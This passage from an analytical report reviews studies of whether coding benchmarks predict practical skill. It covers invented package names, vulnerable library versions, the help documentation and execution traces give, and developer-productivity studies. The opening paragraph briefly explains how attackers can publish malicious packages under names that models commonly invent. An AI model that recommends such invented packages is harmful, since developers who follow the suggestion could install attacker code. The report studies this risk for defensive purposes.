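Invented imports appeared in 25 of the 100 programs. A program with an invented import usually crashes at once, but an invented package name can be more dangerous than an invented function. An attacker who notices that models often suggest the same nonexistent package can publish malicious code under that name, and the next developer who follows the suggestion will install it.

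In a test of 16 models by Spracklen and colleagues, 5.2% of the package names from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were invented, according to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Those models are now old, and newer ones probably do better. In LibEvoBench, the newer model invented fewer function names. When the prompt described a changed PyTorch function and gave the version, GPT-4.1 answered with a name not found in any version 15.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% for GPT-5.5. On SciPy, the rate fell from 7.3% to 0.5%.

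A standard-library test can detect some invented code, such as a call to a `datetime` function that doesn't exist, but it can't measure how often a model would tell a developer to install a package that doesn't exist.

### Versions with known vulnerabilities

The import below comes with a version number that a model chose for `cryptography`, a library for encrypting data:

```python
import cryptography  # version==41.0.3
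```

This version installs without an error and runs, but it has seven entries in the public catalogue of known security vulnerabilities. Ordinary tests of the program's output would not reveal these vulnerabilities.

Wang and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version number beside each third-party import. Depending on the model, between 36.7% and 55.7% of the answers involved at least one version with a known vulnerability. Most of these vulnerabilities were public before the model's training data ended. The models strongly favoured a few old releases. For the web library `requests`, 75% of the version labels were 2.31.0, a vulnerable version.

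Some of these versions were chosen by the researchers, who filled in the latest release as of February 2026 whenever a model left out a version number. The most common vulnerable version in the results, Django 6.0.1, came out after the training data of nine of the ten models had ended, so most of its appearances probably come from this rule. GPT-5.4's main result depends less on the rule because the model named a version for 95% of its library uses, and 46.2% of its answers were affected by vulnerabilities. When the researchers asked for a separate list of requirements instead, it named versions for only 6% of uses, yet 28.1% of its answers were still affected. Most of those vulnerabilities must have been in the releases that the researchers filled in.

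The rates would also be lower for a more ordinary mix of code, because the study included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability and gave extra weight to less common libraries. Even when a library has a recorded vulnerability, an attacker may not be able to exploit a program that uses it, since the program may never use the affected part.

About 11% of the library versions that models named in the study matched no published release. One recurring example was `opencv-python==4.8.0`, where the real release numbers have a fourth part, such as 4.8.0.74. Other versions existed but would not install together or were too old for the Python version on the test machine.

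These mistakes can sharply lower a test score even when the code is reasonable. Wang and colleagues also ran 724 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python problems that call libraries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.3% of them with the library versions it chose itself, and most of its programs stopped before any test could run. It passed 45.9% when the researchers supplied the versions. The versions GPT-5.4 chose usually installed, and its score did not improve with the supplied ones.

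### What documentation and tools can fix

Developers rarely write code from memory alone, and the same is true of coding agents that can read documentation and run Python. If a model can correct most of its library mistakes with these tools, a test that withholds them may measure recall that matters little in practice.

In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much documentation helps. They asked 11 models to write a short working example of each of 270 API changes in eight Python libraries, including pandas and PyTorch. The changes were released after the models' training data ended. One prompt contained only a short description of the change, another added the official documentation, and a third also told the model to reason step by step and check its answer.

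The table compares these results with those from two other studies. The percentages in its first two rows are new calculations from published counts and include only answers that used the changed API and ran without an error.

| Help given | What the researchers counted | Without | With |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation, 11 models (Ashik and colleagues) | Working examples | 34% | 58% |
| Documentation and self-checking, 11 models (Ashik and colleagues) | Working examples | 34% | 67% |
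| Documentation and automatic checks, GPT-5 (Majdoub and colleagues) | Library errors in 300 programs | 168 | 104 |
| Documentation and automatic checks, Llama 3 (Majdoub and colleagues) | Library errors in 300 programs | 339 | 176 |
| List of safer versions, GPT-5.4 (Wang and colleagues) | Answers with a vulnerable version | 46.2% | 10.9% |
| List of safer versions, Llama 4 Scout (Wang and colleagues) | Answers with a vulnerable version | 51.7% | 27.6% |

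Documentation helps, but a third of the examples in the study by Ashik and colleagues still failed with the most help. Nearly two-fifths of those failures had causes such as ordinary syntax errors, which have little to do with libraries. In one case that counted as a failure, GPT-4o mini used NumPy's older `unique` function, which still works, instead of the new `unique_values`. In another, it set a SciPy option to `genz-malek` instead of `genz-malik`, a misspelling that running the code once would have revealed.

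The models in that study are also old, and several are very small. Current models would probably do better, but we can't tell from the study by how much. The best model tested was GPT-4o mini, whose share of working examples rose from 57% to 72% with documentation and to 80% with self-checking. But on the 128 functions that developers had modified, its number of working examples fell from 94 to 87 with documentation, then rose to 96 with self-checking.

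Majdoub and colleagues built a more elaborate system for fast-changing agent frameworks. It works out which libraries a task needs, searches for their documentation, writes the program, then checks the imports and sends any problems back for correction. When they removed each part in turn from the DeepSeek-V3 version, removing documentation had the largest effect, raising library errors from 114 to 177. The system helped GPT-5 less with the most common LangChain problem, imports from the wrong place, which fell only from 35 to 31. Its automatic checks compiled the programs without running them, so these results don't show whether the programs did what the user wanted.

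Giving a model a list of safe library versions is much more effective than telling it to avoid vulnerable ones. When Wang and colleagues asked models to avoid vulnerable versions, the share of affected answers fell from 46.2% to 44.0% for GPT-5.4 and rose from 50.5% to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models can't reliably recall which releases have vulnerabilities, but they can copy a safe version from a list supplied by software that checks versions against a vulnerability database.

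A model also has to use the help it is given. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never searched the web when Cipollone and colleagues gave it a search tool for 16,444 PyTorch tasks. They argue that a model looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge, so it has no reason to look up an outdated call that still works. That seems right for calls that run, but the experiment is weak evidence about coding agents because the prompt told the model to output only the missing code, which may have discouraged it from searching.

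None of these four studies tested a full coding agent that could read documentation, run its code and respond to errors. Such an agent should fix many removed functions and wrong imports, because Python reports the line that failed. GPT-4 improved on Exec-CSN after it saw test results, which suggests that such feedback helps, though that model is old too. Running the code helps less with a vulnerable library version or a forgotten `ddof=1`, because neither causes an error.

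A library test without documentation or tools is a reasonable guide to how well a model does at autocomplete, where it often has to suggest a line from memory. The test probably understates how well an agent performs when it can check its own work.

### The standard library changes too

Python's developers sometimes remove parts of the standard library too. Python 3.12 dropped `distutils`, a module for packaging software, so this line now fails:

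```python
from distutils.version import LooseVersion
```

Python 3.12's removal of `distutils` also broke old versions of third-party packages that need it to install. When Wang and colleagues used the package versions that DeepSeek-V3.2 named, 91% of its programs installed and passed an automatic check for API errors under Python 3.10, but 34% did under Python 3.12.

Changes like this are less common in the standard library. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) describes its API as markedly more stable than third-party APIs but doesn't measure the difference. In the three LibEvoBench libraries, between 33% and 71% of API entries changed, appeared or disappeared across the versions tested. Models can therefore still make mistakes from outdated knowledge on a standard-library benchmark, but they have fewer chances to do so, and they never have to choose among package versions.

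### Writing the code instead of importing it

A stronger defence of standalone tests is that a model may not need the library at all. A model that can write the formula for a standard deviation doesn't have to remember which formula NumPy uses by default. If this were true of most libraries, the skill that standalone tests measure could make up for much of the library knowledge they don't test.

Ding and Stevens tried this on a larger scale with zerodep. They used language models to help build 44 Python modules, most of them substitutes for popular third-party libraries. Each module is a single file that imports only the standard library and, in some cases, other zerodep modules. Of the 44 modules, 19 were more than twice as fast as the originals, 11 were within a factor of two, and 6 were less than half as fast. The relative speed of the other 8 depended on the task. The table gives some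 examples.

| Job | Original library | Speed of the new module |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading JSON files that contain comments | commentjson | 75–115 times faster |
| Fetching web pages | httpx | 18–32 times faster |
| Reading YAML configuration files | PyYAML | 6–7 times faster |
| Keeping recent results in memory | cachetools | About the same |
| Reading and writing PNG images | Pillow | 7–45 times slower |
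| Packing data in the protobuf format | protobuf | 6–72 times slower |
| AES encryption in plain Python | PyCryptodome | 300–17,000 times slower |

The large gains in speed come from narrower modules that skip the layers a general-purpose library may use to support plugins and rare options. The large losses occur where the original does its heavy work in a compiled language such as C, because a Python loop over millions of pixels or bytes is much slower. For encryption, Ding and Stevens avoided this loss by calling OpenSSL, a separate program already on the machine, which made their module faster than PyCryptodome. Their module therefore depends on OpenSSL, even though it imports no third-party package.

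The correctness tests gave each module and its original library the same inputs, including empty and malformed ones, and compared the outputs. All 44 modules passed their test suites, but the models had used failed tests to repair the code. Results were more mixed on human-written tests that the models had not seen. The YAML module passed all 67, and a module for converting Markdown passed 80 of 110. A module that retries failed operations passed only 7 of 36, mainly because its specification did not give parameter names. Its code could still be sound, but a developer could not replace the original library with it without making other changes.

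People also did much of the design. Ding and Stevens report that the 13 largest modules always needed a human to plan their structure and typically took more than an hour each. The 14 simplest rarely needed that help and took about ten minutes each.

Replacing a library can be a good choice for small utilities. The original libraries brought in 88 packages maintained by 128 accounts, and removing them leaves fewer versions to choose and fewer outside maintainers to trust. But whoever adopts a replacement has to find and fix its bugs. Avoiding known vulnerabilities also doesn't require abandoning libraries, since a security scan found none in the versions of the original libraries that Ding and Stevens used for comparison.

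The argument that a model can write its own code instead of using a library fails for the libraries that matter most in scientific computing. Ding and Stevens excluded NumPy and PyTorch because these libraries' value depends on fast compiled code. The argument is also weak for existing projects. A developer fixing a Django website needs code that works with Django, and it would make no sense to rewrite the framework.

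A high HumanEval score would not show that a model could build zerodep's replacements for established libraries. The median zerodep module is a 31-kilobyte file that has to reproduce much of a library's behaviour, which is far more than HumanEval's short functions have to do.

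## Does understanding the language itself carry over to practical coding?

A model that has poor recall of NumPy could still be useful if it understood Python well enough to work out how to use the library from documentation and error messages. Brahman and Mahoor rely on something like this when they defend CodeEval, because they treat foundational semantics as the bedrock of reliable software. "Bedrock" could mean that understanding the language is necessary for practical coding, that it is sufficient, or only that the two tend to go together.

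### What would count as evidence

Practical coding probably requires some understanding of the language itself. A model that wrote good Django code but couldn't follow a loop would be a counterexample, but nobody expects to find one. It is more useful to ask how much understanding practical coding requires and whether current models have enough.

If understanding Python is enough for practical coding, a model that can follow any Python program should also succeed with libraries and in existing projects. A model that predicts almost perfectly what programs do but still fails at practical tasks would be a counterexample.

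Testing many models on both their understanding of Python and their practical coding can show whether models that are better at one are usually better at the other. Such a correlation, whatever its cause, would be enough for someone who only wants to rank models. A laboratory that hopes to improve practical coding by teaching a model more about Python needs stronger evidence, which requires training a model on one skill and measuring the other.

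### Asking a model what code does

HumanEval and CodeEval test semantics indirectly, because a model can write correct code by repeating familiar patterns. A more direct test is to show the model a finished program and ask for its output or the value of a variable. For example, what is `result` after Python runs this code?

```python
def add(item, basket=[]):
    basket.append(item)
    return basket

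add("apple")
result = add("pear")
```

The value of `result` is `["apple", "pear"]`. Python creates the default list only once, when it runs the `def` line, so the first call adds "apple" and the second adds "pear" to the same list. Many people would expect `["pear"]`, since neither call supplies a basket and the default is an empty list. Experienced programmers avoid the problem by writing `basket=None` and creating a new list inside the function. A model could copy that habit without being able to explain it, and its code would still pass every test.

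In CRUXEval, a common test of this kind, models predict the outputs of short Python functions and find inputs that would produce a given output. Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *CodeSense* that CRUXEval's functions are synthetic and mostly do random things to strings. They ran the tests of 744 real projects in Python, C and Java, recorded the variables' values at each step, and turned the recordings into 4,483 questions. The questions cover a function's output, the result of one statement, the number of times a loop runs, and whether the program takes a particular branch.

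Three open models predicted outputs much less often on this code:

| Model | CRUXEval | CodeSense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 75% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 50% | 30% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of the 14 models tested, was right only about 20% of the time when a question covered the first three statements of a Python function.

Those scores probably understate how well the models understand the language. In one published question, the model has to give the value of the statement `a[i] = a[j]`, but an assignment statement in Python has no value. In another, a loop runs over the characters of `' 123456789#'`, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B answered that it runs 10 times instead of 11. Roy and colleagues conclude that the model can't reason about looping over a string, but the error could equally come from miscounting the characters.

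CodeSense also offers limited evidence about libraries. Roy and colleagues describe the libraries involved as third-party, but the ones they name, `os`, `sys` and `math`, ship with Python. Function and API calls were among the hardest statements for models, and adding the functions' definitions to the prompt hardly helped. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 22.6% for a small Qwen model and fell from 10.5% to 8.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Roy and colleagues take this to mean that the models' main problem is reasoning about code, and that missing API knowledge matters less. If so, documentation won't make up for a model's inability to follow a program. But their evidence comes from four small models, and documentation did help the models that Ashik and colleagues tested to write working calls, which is easier than working out exactly what a call returns.

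### More complicated programs

A function can be hard to follow without using any third-party library. Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026), in *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, graded 300 Python functions by how many decisions they contain and how deeply those decisions are nested. All of them run with the standard library alone. Two older models had to predict the output of each:

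| Model | Low complexity | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 93.5% | 80.0% | 52.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 87.0% | 69.2% | 47.2% |

None of the 160 functions from HumanEval and MBPP had high complexity. A standalone benchmark built from such problems therefore mostly tests the easier part of understanding Python, and a high score on it only weakly supports any of the three readings.

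The models had to answer without writing out any steps, which makes long calculations much harder. On 60 of the functions, the researchers also asked about the function's purpose, the role of a variable or an edge case. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's accuracy on those questions fell 25 points, from 100% to 75%, compared with 41 points for exact outputs.

In *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) tested newer models as well, including two that reason before answering. Their software, GeneBench, makes benchmark programs more complicated by choosing among 22 kinds of change, such as adding nested loops or moving code into another file. It discards any change that makes the program fail its original tests or become too hard to read.

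One published example starts as a six-line function that trims a string and capitalises its last letter. The rewritten version does the capitalising in a separate thread, with a helper function in another file. It also calls SciPy to run a t-test and scikit-learn to shuffle a list but ignores both results, so a model can predict the output without knowing what a t-test is. Another of the 22 changes replaces built-in calculations with NumPy, which does require some library knowledge, but applying any one change alone hardly affected the models' results.

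GeneBench rewrites programs to make them as complex as real projects, but it only partly succeeds. On a scale where 1 means matching the average buggy class in SWE-bench on all seven complexity measures, the original programs average 0.08 and the rewritten ones 0.21.

### Predicting behaviour and repairing bugs

Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand tested 13 models on the original and rewritten programs. The tasks were predicting inputs and outputs, translating Python into Java, and repairing bugs the researchers had inserted. On the rewritten programs, scores fell by an average of 35.2% of their original value. The last column of the table below shows results from a separate test on 94 real bugs from SWE-bench, in which the researchers told the models which file to look in.

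| Model | Predicting outputs | Translation | Repair, HumanEval | Repair, ClassEval | Real bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 99.0% → 96.0% | 86.0% → 68.0% | 95.7% → 73.2% | 45.0% → 35.0% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.5% → 97.0% | 89.6% → 72.8% | 92.7% → 89.0% | 48.0% → 45.0% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% → 84.5% | 73.2% → 41.2% | 83.5% → 76.8% | 38.0% → 21.0% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 58.5% → 45.0% | 61.6% → 30.0% | 79.9% → 50.6% | 51.0% → 38.0% | 10.6% |
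| Average of all 13 | 57.2% → 46.2% | 43.5% → 21.7% | 66.4% → 45.3% | 32.1% → 20.6% | 17.6% |

The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, could still predict nearly every output after the rewriting. Yet o4-mini repaired only 35% of the rewritten ClassEval programs, which are whole classes, and 59% of the real bugs. This counts against the idea that understanding is sufficient. The comparison is imperfect because the prediction questions used short CRUXEval functions and the repair tasks used longer programs. A better experiment would ask a model to predict the behaviour of the programs it fails to repair.

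(CodeLlama-13B's instruction-tuned version predicted 44.5% of the original CRUXEval outputs here. The smaller CodeLlama-7B managed 76% on the 46 CRUXEval functions in the complexity study, so that study probably used easier ones.)

There is better evidence that understanding the language is necessary for practical coding than that it is sufficient. The ten models outside the top three predicted between 32% and 59% of the original outputs, and none fixed more than 17% of the real bugs. But these models are also older or smaller, which could explain both results.

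Across all 13 models, output prediction correlates at 0.91 with success on the real bugs (calculated for this report from the published scores). Without the top three models, the correlation is −0.07. Two of the remaining ten fixed no bugs, probably because they could read too little text at once, but excluding them as well gives −0.09. Output prediction thus separated the three strong models from the ten weak ones but did not help rank the weak ones. The same range restriction affects comparisons between standalone and library tasks.

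Even so, it did better than one of the repair tests. DeepSeekCoder-33B repaired more of the original ClassEval programs than o4-mini, but fixed less than a fifth as many real bugs.

Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand argue that GeneBench can stand in for real projects because the average repair rates on its programs are closer to the 17.6% for real bugs than the rates on the original programs were. The match is poor for individual models, but their differences run in opposite directions and cancel out in the average. GPT-4o repaired 21% of the rewritten ClassEval programs and 48% of the real bugs, while DeepSeekCoder-33B repaired 38% of the rewritten programs and 11% of the real bugs.

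### Teaching a model how programs run

Training experiments can separate the effect of understanding from that of model size, because researchers start from the same model and change only what it learns. One way to teach a model semantics is to train it on execution traces, which record the values of a program's variables line by line. A trace of the second call to `add` would show `basket` as `["apple"]` before the `append` line and `["apple", "pear"]` after it.

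For *CWM* (2025), Meta's researchers trained models with 8 billion parameters on different mixtures of data, keeping the total amount of training the same. Each row of this table adds one kind of data to the row above:

| Training data | CRUXEval outputs | CRUXEval inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline mixture | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Adding GitHub pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
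| Adding execution traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Adding recordings of agents at work in repositories | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Training on execution traces raised output prediction accuracy from 45% to 74% but made no visible difference to the number of SWE-bench issues resolved. This is the most informative result on whether understanding the language is the bedrock of practical coding, because the training clearly worked but didn't improve performance on repository tasks. Practical work at that level also doesn't seem to require very accurate tracing, perhaps because an agent can run the code and see what it does.

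The traces could still help slightly, because with 500 tasks the difference between two such scores has a margin of error of about 5 points if the scores are independent. Even the 3.7-point gain from agent recordings is therefore uncertain. The CWM team also used a more sensitive measure, which was how well each model predicted the text of agents' work on SWE-bench tasks. The error was 0.37 before the traces, 0.38 with them and 0.29 once the agent recordings were included, which again suggests that the recordings helped and the traces did not.

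The traces also went beyond toy programs. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) reports that the full-size CWM was trained on traces of more than 120 million functions, along with 21,000 runnable repositories and 262,000 programming contest solutions.

The CWM comparison doesn't include a library benchmark, but Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used BigCodeBench in *Do Code Semantics Help?*. They trained three small models to repair programs, with or without traces in the training examples, and tried five ways of writing the traces. The "with" columns below show averages across the five, calculated for this report from the published scores.

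| Model | CRUXEval outputs, without traces | With | BigCodeBench, without traces | With |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 56.6% | 55.8% | 45.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 55.8% | 31.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.5% | 56.9% | 25.1% | 28.0% |

Wang, Xie and colleagues conclude that traces have limited value for training. Their experiment is less informative about transfer than it looks, because the traces barely changed output prediction, so the models probably gained little understanding that could have carried over to libraries. Gemma's gain on BigCodeBench is the exception, but it only reached 28.0%, below the 29.8% it scored before any of this training.

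A better experiment would use traces that show what library calls do. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes 1.3 million programs paired with traces, covering 5,430 libraries in 14 languages. This data could support such an experiment.

### Practising on small problems

Another approach is to train a model on self-contained problems and see whether it improves inside a project. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They put each problem in a dummy project, so the model used the same tools as in a real one, and trained the model on recordings of successful solutions. This training did not transfer effectively to 50 of the easier SWE-bench tasks. Training on a simple repository exercise, writing the documentation for a given function, worked better.

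Other results from the same experiments suggest why. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B initially resolved 1.8% of SWE-bench Verified. The table shows its score after training on about 500 examples of each exercise.

| Exercise | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- |
| Find a function from its description and add a comment | 12.8% |
| Fix a reported issue | 10.6% |
| Rewrite a missing function | 7.8% |
| Find everything that a function calls | 6.4% |

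The most effective exercise involved no new code. This model's main weakness was probably in navigating a project and editing files, which more lessons about Python would not have fixed. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model only had to describe its plan in a message, without editing a file.

Training on repository issues, like training on standalone problems, can transfer poorly. Training on R2E-Gym, a collection of repository issues, raised a larger Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 34.4%, but lowered its score from 9.0% to 4.4% on a related benchmark that involves writing tests instead of fixes.

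### Practising on real projects

Training on repository tasks has improved scores on small problems in at least one experiment. *SWE-RL* (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B only on fixing issues, rewarding fixes that resembled the human developers' changes. For comparison, it trained a second copy to imitate worked examples of code edits, mixed with general coding and conversation data.

| Test | Original model | Rewarded for fixes | Trained to imitate |
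| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval+ (standalone functions) | 76.2% | 79.9% | 73.2% |
| CRUXEval outputs | 61.9% | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| CRUXEval inputs | 60.5% | 71.6% | 68.4% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (libraries), first format | 28.4% | 28.4% | 25.7% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (libraries), second format | 29.1% | 29.1% | 24.3% |

The model that practised fixing issues became much better at predicting outputs, although it was not trained to do so. *SWE-RL* attributes this to general reasoning skills, such as checking assumptions and breaking a problem into parts. That is plausible, because the model's mathematics score also rose, from 70.9% to 73.7% when the marking ignored formatting. The model may have learned to apply what it already knew about Python more carefully.

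The imitating model also improved at predicting outputs but not at coding. It gained 13 points on CRUXEval output prediction and lost a few points on both HumanEval+ and the library problems, though losses that small could be chance.

SWE-RL lists library use among the skills that improved, but its BigCodeBench-Hard results show no change in either format. The benchmark has only 148 problems, so it could miss a modest gain. Still, someone who saw only the HumanEval+ and CRUXEval scores would have expected the new model to write better library code, but it didn't on these problems.

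## Do benchmark scores predict what developers get done?

Benchmark scores sometimes predict what developers get done, but only roughly. In an experiment with older models, programmers usually finished tasks faster with higher-scoring models, but a much higher score didn't always save much more time. A 2026 study of far stronger models found no measurable increase in finished work when developers moved to a higher-scoring one. Neither study compared how well standalone and library benchmarks predict the same outcome. Studies of which model's code developers prefer come closer to that comparison, and they give little reason to expect that adding libraries would make scores a reliable predictor.

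### A timed experiment

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, chose models with clearly different HumanEval and MBPP scores and measured how much each one helped people. Their 243 participants, four-fifths of them computer science students, worked either alone or with one of seven models. Three of the models suggested code in the editor, and four answered questions in a chat window. The researchers assigned models at random, except that they added GPT-4o later, after its release.

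Participants had 35 minutes to finish as many tasks as they could. Of the 17 tasks, nine were algorithm problems (eight from HumanEval), four involved completing or extending existing code, and four involved data analysis with pandas. One pandas task showed a table and what it should become without explaining the change, so participants had to notice, for example, that one new column was a running total of an old one. The model had information about a task only if the participant described it, as when a developer's intentions aren't written down anywhere.

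Participants without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. The table lists the models from lowest to highest benchmark score and combines the autocomplete and chat versions.

| Model | Change in average time per task | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | not reported |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | −60 seconds | 0.10 |

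The first three models saved time in the same order as their scores, but three models would fall in that order by chance one time in six. GPT-4o did not fit the pattern, although the differences among the best three models are too small to measure with groups of this size. The weakest model was probably less useful than the others. No model led participants to complete significantly more tasks, perhaps because the session was short.

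Mozannar and colleagues also argue that the time saved was not proportional to the gains in benchmark scores. The chat version of CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher on HumanEval than the 7B version, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster. They suggest that, beyond some point, higher scores may bring little practical benefit.

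That is plausible, because even a perfect model can't shorten the time people spend reading the task and checking the answer. But the data are too noisy to establish it. The 95% interval runs from 2.8% to 38.7% for the first speed-up and from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster for the second, so the two true effects could easily be equal.

### Help with pandas, but not with HumanEval problems

The models helped most with tasks that HumanEval leaves out. With a model, participants finished the data tasks 26.3% faster and the editing tasks 17.1% faster, but took 11.4% longer on the algorithm problems. Mozannar and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. One possible reason is that a short algorithm is quick to write by hand, so explaining it to a model takes more time than it saves.

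The experiment's rules probably exaggerated the benefit for pandas. Participants couldn't search the web as they could at work, so anyone who forgot a pandas function had to ask the model or do without it.

These figures show that a model's average benefit can depend heavily on the kind of work. The same model might help a company that writes mostly data-analysis code more than one that writes mostly algorithms. Because the figures combine all the models, they don't show whether HumanEval scores predicted time saved on the pandas tasks in particular.

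### Nineteen days without Fable 5

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), the newest direct test, compared the same developers with and without access to a higher-scoring model, Claude Fable 5. A US export control directive cut off access to the model on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released it, until 1 July. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8.

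Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, along with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and had no recorded use of Fable 5. The data came from public GitHub pull requests whose descriptions named the Claude model involved. The main outcome was whether each pull request was merged, meaning accepted into the project's code, within seven days. Hua fitted this equation, in which the outcome is 1 for a merge and 0 otherwise:

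outcome = developer + day + β₀ × before release + β₁ × first three days + β₃ × after return + error

The developer term accounts for lasting differences between people, and the day term accounts for anything that affected everyone on the same date. The β terms apply only to the Fable 5 group and compare each period with the suspension. The estimated effect of having Fable 5, the average of β₁ and β₃, is 1.4 percentage points (95% interval: −1.4 to +4.3).

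β₀ is a check on the method, because it compares two periods in which nobody had Fable 5. It should be near zero, and it came out at −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. That is compatible with zero, but it also means that the design can produce a difference larger than the main result when the available model hasn't improved.

Hua then examined five ordinary upgrades, comparing 1,208 developers' pull requests in the week before each release with those in the week after. Both analyses used Anthropic's own scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repository tasks.

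| Change of model | SWE-Bench Pro score | Change in merge rate, in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 53.4% → 64.3% | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 64.3% → 69.2% | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 69.2% → 79.2% | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 79.2% → 89.9% | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 63.2% → 81.3% | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 (suspension study) | 69.2% → 80.0% | +1.4 (−1.4 to +4.3) |

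Across the five upgrades, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). The fall after Opus 4.7 may be partly due to a fault in the Claude Code agent during the same week.

Hua mentions SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores only in the discussion and doesn't use a standalone-function benchmark, so the study doesn't test HumanEval or CodeEval. It does show that a benchmark can use real projects, with all their libraries, and still fail to predict a particular outcome.

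### What merges can and can't show

Even during the suspension, about 92% of the Fable 5 group's pull requests were merged within a week, so a better model could have raised the merge rate by only about 8 points. The developers also used Fable 5 for just part of their work, especially after it returned. Adjusting for this, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points for pull requests that used the model, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. The top of that interval is close to the largest possible gain, so data from the suspension alone can't rule out a substantial benefit.

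The upgrades are more informative because their intervals are narrower. Developers who kept their old model also had slightly lower merge rates after the releases. After subtracting that shared decline, the merge rate of developers who upgraded changed by −1.1 points, with an upper limit of +0.9, when a gain of about 5 points was possible. This comparison is weaker in another way, because the developers who upgraded chose to do so.

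Some other outcomes had more room to improve than the merge rate. About 19% of the pull requests that ran automated checks, such as tests and builds, failed at least one. That share changed by +0.3 percentage points after an upgrade, with an interval from −1.4 to +2.0. This is stronger evidence than the merge rate that the new models made little difference to whether code worked, at least as far as the projects' own checks could detect.

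A merge is also weak evidence of quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from another account. If a better model mostly produces code that a strict reviewer would prefer, this study probably wouldn't detect the improvement. The sample may also be unusual, because only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description, although Hua found that those naming the model were merged about as often as the others.

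The merge rate also doesn't measure how long the work took. If developers had used any time they saved to do more work, the number of merged pull requests should have risen. After upgrades, it rose by 2.4% relative to developers who didn't switch, but the interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%. The study therefore can't rule out a 10% increase in output, which would matter to most companies.

Developers might also give better models harder work, which would hide an improvement. Hua found no change in the length of pull request descriptions, the number of files they mentioned or the share of pull requests that added features. These are crude measures of difficulty, so a change in difficulty could have gone unnoticed.

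Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks that older models can already do. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. If Hua is right, the hard problems that separate models on SWE-Bench Pro rarely come up in the work people delegate. That seems likely to me, and it would also explain why so many pull requests were merged before the upgrades. Faults in the benchmark's tests may also contribute.

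Studies of other outcomes have found gains from better models. Hua cites one in which contributions to open-source Python packages rose after a 2022 upgrade to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Another found that each year of model progress cut the time people needed for assigned consulting, data-analysis and management tasks by about 8%. Researchers who assign tasks can make them hard enough for a better model to help, but developers' everyday requests may not be that hard.

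A company that judges models by its own merge rates instead of benchmarks could also be misled. When Hua pooled pull requests from seven days in July and August, those naming Opus 4.8 had a merge rate 2.6 percentage points higher than those naming Fable 5. Much of that difference came from which developers used each model and on which projects. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

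### Developers' votes

Because finished work is hard to measure, some researchers ask developers which of two answers they prefer. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built Copilot Arena, an extension for a popular code editor that shows completions from two models, one above the other. Accepting one counts as a vote for its model. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

*BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets people chat with two anonymous models, run the resulting programs and then vote. Its ranking also covers ten models and uses 4,731 votes. The table gives each ranking's correlation with other rankings.

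| Compared with | What it measures | Copilot Arena | BigCodeArena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena, coding questions | Votes on chat answers | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Chatbot Arena, all questions | Votes on chat answers | 0.48 | not reported |
| BigCodeBench | Python problems that call libraries | 0.10 or lower | 0.43 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | 0.10 or lower | not compared |
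| LiveBench | A mixture of automatically marked tasks | 0.10 or lower | not compared |

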